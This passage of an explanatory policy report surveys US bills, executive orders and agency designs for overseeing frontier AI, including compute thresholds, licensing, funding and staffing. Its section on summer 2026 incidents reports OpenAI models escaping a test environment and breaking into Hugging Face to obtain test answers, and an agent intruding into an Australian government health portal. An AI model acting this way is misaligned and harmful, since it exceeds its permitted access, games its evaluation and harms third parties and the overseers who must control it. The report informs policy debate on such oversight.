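# A US Federal AI Agency and Compute Limits on Training Large Models: Proposals, Arguments and Enforcement

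## What is being proposed and how it reached Congress

No US federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several bills before Congress would change that for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The bills variously propose a federal body to oversee these models, a power to suspend dangerous ones, and a limit on their capability or on the computing power used to build them. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the main bills. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

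### Training and computing power

A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these weights. A program gives the model a passage of text with the next word hidden, the model guesses the word, and the program shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. This happens over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on tasks, such as writing code that has to pass a test, and reinforce whatever led to success. The result is a file of weights that the owner, or a thief, can copy and run on other machines.

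A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, usually written as a power of ten, while hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. The total that recurs in US policy is 10^26 FLOP.

A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. One such chip would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to reach 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand of them would need 10^6 seconds, or under twelve days, if every chip ran at its theoretical maximum. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a month or more is a better guess. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into large data centers with very fast internal links.

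Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

### What a regulator can do that a standards office cannot

The federal government already tests frontier models, by agreement with the companies, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in spring 2026, according to *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) pointed out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing anything about the tests and did not cover other frontier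 companies.

A company that declines to take part in voluntary testing breaks no law. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the company, and the company decides what to do. A regulatory agency, by contrast, has powers Congress gives it by statute. It can write rules that bind every company in its field, demand records, send inspectors, and fine violators or take them to court. Some agencies can also withhold a license, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can for reactors.

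### A body, a limit and a compute threshold

Public debate often conflates three ideas: a new government body, limits on highly capable systems, and controls on training compute. The limits can be an emergency order against one model or a general pause or ban. A law can contain any of the three without the others, and the government has already tried some of them separately. A 2023 executive order required reporting above a compute threshold but did not create a regulator or forbid anything. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models, without a new agency or a compute threshold. An agency could also license models based on capability tests without measuring training compute.

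The separation matters for judging the arguments because showing that 10^26 FLOP is a poor proxy for danger weakens the case for that threshold but not the case for an emergency power.

The main bills and drafts mix these ideas differently. WLRN, in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, described most of them in September 2026:

- The Frontier Act, from Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), would put an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department to license private assessors, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".
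- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), would set up a federal program to assess and monitor advanced AI systems.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat), would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced development until that department has issued safety rules, and permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability.
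- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way of shutting them down.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Reps. Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to find and control AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step.
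- A revision of a 2023 bill by Sens. John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), still in draft in September, would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

Earlier in 2026, Sanders and other lawmakers also proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers. The moratorium would restrict the supply of computing power in general rather than large training runs specifically.

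### The 2023 licensing proposals

The best-known early call for a licensing agency came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On May 16, 2023, he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also take the license away, as Understanding AI reported in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Elsewhere in his testimony he was more tentative, saying the government "might consider" licensing and testing for models above "a threshold of capabilities" (The Washington Times, 2023). Both versions based the requirement on a model's capabilities, and Altman gave no figure for compute in either.

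The law firm Pillsbury listed Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham as senators who supported a federal AI agency at that hearing. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, praised Altman afterwards. That September, he and Hawley published a five-part framework for legislation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, listed its licensing regime first. An independent oversight body would run the regime and could audit companies. According to *Oversight of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the framework would also let private citizens sue over harms such as breaches of privacy. It would make clear that Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI.

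Altman's enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when he told the Senate that the country needed to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called that testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

### Two executive orders

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president certain powers over industry for the sake of national defense. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had to require companies to report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or planned to train. The reports had to cover:

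- the training itself and how the company protected it against theft or tampering,
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company secured them,
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behavior out of a model.

The order defined such models partly by what they could do. According to the annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, they perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A company cannot be sure in advance whether a model will meet that description, so the order set interim thresholds until the Commerce Department worked out its own technical conditions. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also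 had to report them if the machines sat in a single data center, were connected by fast links, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which is the hundred thousand chips of the earlier example. The 10^26 figure therefore began as a temporary threshold for reporting, and companies that filed their reports could train models of any size.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His administration took a renewed interest in frontier models after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic said the model could exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In May, Trump postponed signing a first version of a new order because he disliked "certain aspects of it". He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

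The new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

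David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime. That overstates the clause, which means only that this section of the order does not authorize licensing. Congress could still create a licensing regime, and agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws. The Congressional Research Service listed ways the voluntary system could fail: big developers might stay out, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problems. It also noted that the order came with no new money. Sanders welcomed the acknowledgment that AI posed a real threat but complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

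### The incidents of summer 2026

The following month OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) confirmed the breach on July 21. It had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual restraints switched off and no direct connection to the internet. The models found a way out of the test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

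Casar responded by calling for independent testing and incident disclosure to be mandatory, as Henrys reported in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*. One of the models involved in the incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, told Henrys that his firm's agents already got similar results without the latest models. If he is right, overseeing only the largest models would miss part of the problem.

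A second case became public in September, though it happened before the first. In June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) described it as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese knew of no wider compromise of the network. He was angry that the company had not notified his government until September 10.

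### September to December 2026

Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, warning that he would introduce legislation to pause AI development if they did not act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026). He and Casar announced their bill on September 3. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. In the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they also promised to direct the US to seek international agreements banning it.

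Then a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay, citing the Hugging Face breach and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

Trump rejected the idea two days later. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the campaign against AI was a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, as CityNews reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In other posts, which Business Standard collected in *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he called an AI takeover a "HOAX" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.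 He also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. So he objected to standing rules but was content for his own administration to intervene case by case.

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, counted several such bipartisan efforts, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a recess that ran past the election. Sanders and Casar released their full bill on September 23, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and endorsements from several employees of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

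That control ends in January, because Democrats won both houses in the November midterms.

On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, in Hindustan Times, reports that he cited polling in which 81% of Americans thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI and 70% opposed data centers in their communities. The data center figure is weak evidence for his bill, because people can oppose a data center nearby without wanting a ban on superintelligence. He also pointed to recent disruptions in air travel, banking and email, and said they could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns", as Common Dreams quoted him in *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). This was conjecture, but OpenAI has admitted that in the Australian breach, which he also mentioned, its models "took actions we did not intend".

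Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. TechRadar, in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, contrasted his permanent ban with OpenAI's idea of limits that rise as safety techniques improve, so even the companies now asking for restraint want something much milder. After the midterms, most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would still take two-thirds of both chambers.

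## The forms a federal AI body could take

Since late 2024, lawmakers have written at least five detailed designs for a federal AI body. Four of the five would put it in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. The designs differ on who chooses the head, how much funding the body gets and how it may hire. These details matter because a body can have large legal powers but nobody to use them.

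The most ambitious design is the Department of Artificial Intelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice.

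A narrower bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Mitt Romney introduced it with four other senators in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

Two proposals from June 2026 would write CAISI into law. No statute establishes it now, so a commerce secretary can rename it, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025, or close it without asking Congress. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft, would have given CAISI a large budget and a role in regulation. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), House bill H.R. 9363, also led by Obernolte, would do much less. The House Science Committee advanced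 the bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part of their June draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the House as H.R. 9925. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security most of the duties that the draft had given CAISI's director.

| Body | Where it sits | Who appoints the head | What it could order | Money | Special hiring powers |
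| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence (Sanders and Casar, 2026) | New cabinet-level agency | President with Senate consent, if it follows other departments | Enforce the ban on superintelligence; supervise removal of dangerous capabilities | No figure in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary |
| AI Safety Review Office (Romney, 2024) | Commerce | President with Senate consent | Block a release; fine violators up to $1 million a day | $50 million | Up to 50 people outside civil service rules, plus staff on loan |
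| CAISI (June 2026 draft) | Commerce | Commerce secretary | License and discipline private assessors | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No cap on technical experts |
| CAISI, with a new name (House Science bill, 2026) | National Institute of Standards and Technology, inside Commerce | Commerce secretary | Nothing | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Up to 15 people |
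| Under Secretary for AI Security (July 2026) | Commerce | Commerce secretary | Write binding rules; license private assessors | Fees for a registry only | None |

### What the head could order

Of the four Commerce designs, Romney's would have given its under secretary the most direct power. The under secretary could have forbidden a model's release after reviewing it, and anyone who knowingly released it anyway would have faced up to ten years in prison. The under secretary could also have fined companies without going to court first.

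The FRONTIER Act splits these powers. The under secretary would write the rules and license the private assessors who judge developers' safeguards, but only the commerce secretary could suspend a model. The US attorney general or a state attorney general would have to sue to impose most fines. A company could therefore have to deal with three sets of officials over one violation, but no single appointee could shut down a model on a whim.

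The June draft would have CAISI's director set standards for the private assessors, read their findings and refer violations to the attorney general. The House Science bill, in a subsection headed "Prohibition on regulations", gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The center would test models by voluntary agreement, much as CAISI does now, and would mainly gain a legal footing. The bill also invites the commerce secretary to study whether the center should leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology and whether it needs more authority.

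Under both CAISI texts, no federal, state or local government may regulate an activity using information that a company gave the center about it. This restriction makes sense in the House Science bill, because companies will share more with a voluntary tester if they do not expect legal trouble as a result. It fits badly in the June draft, where the same center would receive audit results and refer cases for enforcement. A company facing enforcement could argue that the restriction also covers audit results, and the draft does not clearly say whether it does.

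### Who chooses the head

The president nominates the Commerce Department's under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. Senators can question a nominee in public about expertise and financial ties, and can refuse to confirm the nominee. Romney's bill followed this practice and required the nominee to have experience in national security.

The FRONTIER Act does not follow it. The bill creates the office in one line of its definitions, as an under secretary "who shall be appointed by the Secretary", and requires no qualifications. The method of appointment probably carried over from the June draft, which gave most of these duties to a center director, a position a secretary normally fills. The sponsors then gave the job a higher title and much more authority without changing how it is filled.

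The one real advantage of appointment by the secretary is speed. Senate confirmation can take months, which would leave little time to spare under a 180-day deadline. But the secretary can also change course quickly and with little explanation. In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its choice for CAISI director, a former Anthropic researcher named Burns, and picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over unrestricted military use of its technology, which may or may not have been the reason. The process required neither an explanation from the department nor a hearing for Fall.

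The new under secretary would have far more influence over companies than a CAISI director has today, which strengthens the case for a hearing. For example, developers who black out parts of their public safety reports would have to send the under secretary the full versions.

All five bodies would sit under the president, and none would be an independent commission of the kind that can include members from both parties.

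### Money and staff

A bill that "authorizes" $100 million allows Congress to provide up to that amount in a later spending law, but does not itself provide any money. Congress often provides less than the authorized amount. The authorization still matters because it gives the office a basis for requesting money when the appropriations committees divide up the budget.

The proposed funding is small compared with what the largest AI companies spend. The FRONTIER Act defines a "very large" developer partly by AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. The $100 million a year in the June draft is 3% of that annual figure, and the $20 million in the House Science bill is 0.6%. An overseer needs people who can follow what the companies are doing, though it does not need to match their spending.

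Fees are a second source of money and in some ways a better one. Under the June draft, the director could charge large developers and private assessors enough to cover the center's costs, and could spend the proceeds without waiting for Congress. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a public register of those developers, not to pay for writing rules, licensing assessors or reading incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan covers all nine sections of the bill, and none of them provides a budget or staff.

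Hiring is probably the harder problem. Most federal agencies recruit under civil service rules and pay on a government-wide scale. AI companies want to hire most of the people who can evaluate a frontier model, and they offer several times the pay. The June draft would let the commerce secretary hire any number of scientists and engineers outside those rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The House Science bill has the same pay ceiling but limits these hires to 15, which is perhaps enough for one good team in cybersecurity or biology but not both.

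Besides the 50 special hires, Romney's bill would have required eight named agencies, among them the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, to each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office would have started with people who already knew about weapons and held security clearances. But lent employees eventually return to their own agencies, and agencies do not always lend their best people.

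Two of the designs would also set an expiry date for CAISI's legal basis, three years after enactment under the June draft and five years under the House Science bill. Specialists thinking of leaving a company to work there might reasonably want to know how long the office will last.

### One deadline under two designs

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would both require the government to open a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents within 180 days of enactment. Developers and members of the public could use it to report incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model.

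Under the June draft, the commerce secretary has 60 days to establish the center and then three months to appoint its director. If the secretary takes all of that time, the director arrives at about day 150, only a month before the deadline. But CAISI's existing staff could start work on the first day, and the center could recruit security engineers outside the normal hiring process. The center would also have an authorized budget, though the fees would come later because the director has to set them by a formal rule.

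Under the FRONTIER Act, the same 180 days begin before the office exists. The secretary has to find and vet an under secretary, who then needs staff and a secure computer system, because the bill restricts the reports to people with a specific need to see them. Developers do not start paying the registry fee until a year after enactment, so the Commerce Department would have to take money and staff from its other offices, most obviously CAISI.

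The reporting channel is also the easy part. In the same 180 days the under secretary must issue three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers have to publish,
- the licensing and oversight of private assessors,
- criteria for when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new duties.

Each rule has to go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments, considers them and explains its final decision. Suppose the appointment takes 60 days and the comment period lasts 45. That leaves 75 days to draft all three proposals, read the comments and write the final rules. Even an established agency with a full legal staff would struggle to do this.

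The sponsors meanwhile shortened the deadline for developers to report an incident from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The office receiving the reports would have fewer people to read them.

Agencies often miss deadlines that Congress sets, and the consequences depend on how the rest of the law is written. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to publish a safety framework a year after enactment even if the rules were late, because the bill itself lists the topics to cover. But without the rules there would be no minimum standard, and each company could decide how much was enough. The requirement to hire a private assessor would not start, because it begins a year after the under secretary first licenses an assessor with room for a client. Any delay in licensing would therefore delay assessment by the same amount.

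Under the Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, a slow start would hurt the developers, because the pause would last until the department had its rules in place. AI companies would therefore have a strong interest in getting the department funded and staffed quickly, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a company that disliked oversight would benefit if the office were unstaffed.

A page or two on funding and hiring would fix much of this weakness, and the sponsors could copy most of it from their own June draft. They may be doing so. Trahan published a revised outline of the bill on November 19, but no bill text had followed by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revision the article describes would let states keep rules that protect people more than the federal ones do. Lieu was drafting a second House plan at the same time,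 which he called "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". Until there is text for either plan, nobody can say whom it would put in charge or with what budget.

### Giving the work to existing agencies

Several bills avoid the start-up problem by using existing departments rather than creating a new regulator. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the Department of Homeland Security its powers, including the power to order a shutdown, and require rules within 90 days. That is half the time the FRONTIER Act allows, but the department already has lawyers, investigators and a budget. As introduced in the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would place an evaluation program in the Energy Department.

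Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would divide the work between the Commerce Department, which would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and others, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which would examine models before release. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA has plenty of both in cybersecurity, but the reviews would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, where it would presumably need help from other agencies. To protect developers from government delays, the bill would let a company release its model if the review misses its deadline.

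The ROOT CAUSE Act, proposed by House Republicans, would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* explains that the board would investigate major incidents, including attacks linked to AI, work out their causes and suggest ways to prevent a repeat. It could not regulate anyone, and its findings could not make anyone liable. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes on a similar principle, since people tend to be franker with an investigator who cannot punish them. But the transportation board is independent, while this one would belong to an agency that may have helped handle the incident under investigation.

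A companion bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, deals only with hiring. It would have CISA run a pilot program to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. This is a modest step, but any of the new bodies would need a similar program.

### The AI czar and the "AI Force"

On September 19, a week after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said in a social media post that he was "forming the AI Force, much like I did Space Force" and would soon name an AI "czar". *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"* (Pantazi, 2026) described the announcement as part of a widening fight over how fast AI should move. By the following Monday, officials and executives inside and outside the administration were competing for the czar's job, according to *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026).

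Trump's plan is hard to compare with the other proposals because it had almost no detail. The Indian Express' *Trump wants an 'AI force'. What does that actually mean?* (2026) pointed out that he had given it no structure, budget, leader or start date, and had not said whether it would be military or civilian. The comparison with Space Force is also misleading, because a president cannot create an equivalent by announcing it in a post. Congress created Space Force by statute in 2019 as a branch of the armed forces, with its own budget and chain of command.

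Describing the AI Force's purpose, Trump said the government would "cherish" the industry and "watch over it", according to Republic World's *Trump Announces 'AI Force', Plans to Appoint 'AI Czar'*. He said the government would look for bad uses of AI through the existing criminal and civil justice system. On that description, the AI Force would enforce existing laws and would not license or test anything.

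A more familiar form is a czar, usually a White House adviser whom the president appoints without Senate confirmation. A czar has influence but no legal authority over companies. David Sacks, who took the role in December 2024, used it to shape policy and argue against tighter rules. A new czar could persuade the Commerce Department to act, or not to act, under any of the laws described above.

### Congressional committees and the choice of department

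Where a bill puts the body depends partly on which committee its sponsors work through. The House Science Committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its bill puts the center there. The AI Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee, whose Republican members wrote the bills that expand CISA. Committees like to keep important subjects within their jurisdiction, but that is a poor way to decide whether a standards institute, a cybersecurity agency or an intelligence service is best suited to test models.

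A single committee on AI could consider the designs side by side. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, did not rule one out in October. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea in November to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of it.

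## Arguments for and against creating a new body

Several of these bills would give new duties to an existing office, so the need for oversight of frontier AI doesn't by itself justify creating a new body. Someone who wants mandatory testing may prefer that CAISI or the Energy Department run it. People who think CAISI has worked poorly disagree about whether the government should build something better or leave the work to others.

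### Loss of control and the existing agencies

Supporters of a new body point to a gap in the law. US regulators mostly oversee particular products or industries, such as medical devices or banks, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control can do damage before anyone has sold it or put it to a use that a regulator covers. No agency is responsible for preventing this, and supporters say Congress should make one responsible. Obernolte made a short version of the argument at a House hearing the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, saying that the loss of control "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", as quoted in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

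But that mission does not obviously include loss of control. In March, CAISI's parent institute, NIST (2026), listed five focus areas for the center: spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Loss of control might fit under secure deployment, but the breach happened during testing.

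Opponents reply that the government should use existing laws. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Dave Karpf cites her view with approval in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). But these laws mostly apply after the harm is done, and they do not always cover the harms AI causes. The federal computer crime statute, for instance, punishes people who intentionally break into a computer, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the models to break into one.

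Even some opponents of a central regulator think policing harmful uses is not enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day. In this scenario, the police would have to pursue each case, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent further frauds.

A new body need not duplicate the work of existing regulators. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a layered system in which housing and consumer protection agencies keep handling bias and exploitation in their own fields, while separate rules cover the harms that only frontier models can cause. This leaves open who should apply the frontier rules. Instead of creating a new body, Congress could give CAISI or another existing office the authority it lacks.

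### Pooling scarce expertise

Few people can test a frontier model well, and many agencies need the results. A single team could pool specialists, computing power and access to the companies, and serve the whole government better than a dozen small teams competing to hire the same people. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, said when she left in February 2025 that no other group in government could match the technical skill of its staff (Fortune, 2025). She was praising her own team, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a similar assessment and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, as one of its members.

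The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of what happens without a new body. It says the White House hastily set up a task force after Anthropic announced the model, and that the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later.

IFP also estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run a bare-bones center and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan from a government technology fund. A technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so the appropriation would pay for fewer than thirty, with nothing left for computing. That estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, but Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level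 jobs at around $400,000.

Support for giving CAISI more money crosses party lines. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that the center needed resources to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, also called for more capacity. But Congress has given the center the same $10 million three years in a row. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million, but a House rule kept his bill at $20 million, according to Transformer's sources.

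Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, roughly six times CAISI's funding with the loan and eight times without it. Transformer reports that it has more than three times the staff. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This is decent evidence that money and staff matter, although CAISI may have found problems that nobody made public. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, so the comparison supports a well-funded testing office more than a regulator.

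Pooling expertise in one body has limits too. IFP expects tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to need help from the Energy and Homeland Security departments, which have much of the relevant knowledge. If the government keeps most of its expertise in one small office, a round of layoffs can also remove a large part of it.

### Who has to explain a decision

Transformer describes the June order against Anthropic's latest models as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

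Supporters of an agency argue that nobody is clearly in charge of AI oversight now. If a statute named one official and set public criteria, Congress could question that official and companies could challenge decisions in court. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint in August, calling the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asking for a public framework in statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

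But Congress could require criteria and written reasons from the commerce secretary without creating a new body. Accountability comes mainly from the duties in the statute, and a new agency with vague duties could be as opaque as the White House was in June. Concentrating the decision also gives a president or a company just one person to pressure.

### Speed, once the agency exists

AI capabilities change within months, while Congress tends to act in short bursts after a frightening event. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI described this pattern to Transformer as "punctuated equilibria". An agency with standing authority could update its tests and rules between those bursts. A new House caucus on AI safety plans to respond quickly to incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, but it can only inform Congress and propose bills.

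One argument against a new agency is that it would be slow at first, when speed may matter most. Two earlier agencies show that how quickly a new agency gets going depends heavily on where its staff come from.

President Obama signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau took up its powers a year later. It had no director until January 2012, which kept it from supervising payday lenders and other nonbank companies. Its staff grew from roughly 660 in fall 2011 to 970 a year later and more than 1,300 in fall 2013. The bureau announced its first enforcement action, against Capital One, two years after the law passed, and its main mortgage rule took effect in January 2014, after three and a half years. Its start was unusually easy financially because its money came from the Federal Reserve, so it did not have to wait for Congress to provide funding.

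The Environmental Protection Agency was much faster. President Nixon proposed it in July 1970, and it opened that December with staff and programs transferred from existing departments. It had about 5,700 employees in its first fiscal year. By the end of April 1971, five months after opening, it had issued national air quality standards.

An AI regulator would probably start more like the consumer bureau, because the main team it could inherit, CAISI, is tiny. It would also need far fewer people than either agency. At IFP's cost estimates, even the $84 million center would employ at most about 240 specialists. A reasonable guess is that a new body would take two or three years to become effective, or less if Congress builds it around CAISI and gives it enough money to hire.

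Ball doubts that Congress would provide the money. He points to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, which enforces restrictions on AI chips. Both parties support that work, yet when Ball wrote, the bureau had outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut.

### Political control and CAISI's record

Another objection is that an administration will be tempted to use decisions about AI models to reward friends or punish critics, because those decisions can be worth billions of dollars to a company. On this view, Congress should avoid creating an office that would make this easier.

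CAISI's recent history gives critics plenty of material:

- In February 2025, recent hires at NIST were expecting to lose their jobs. Axios' *Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) described the institute as "gutted".
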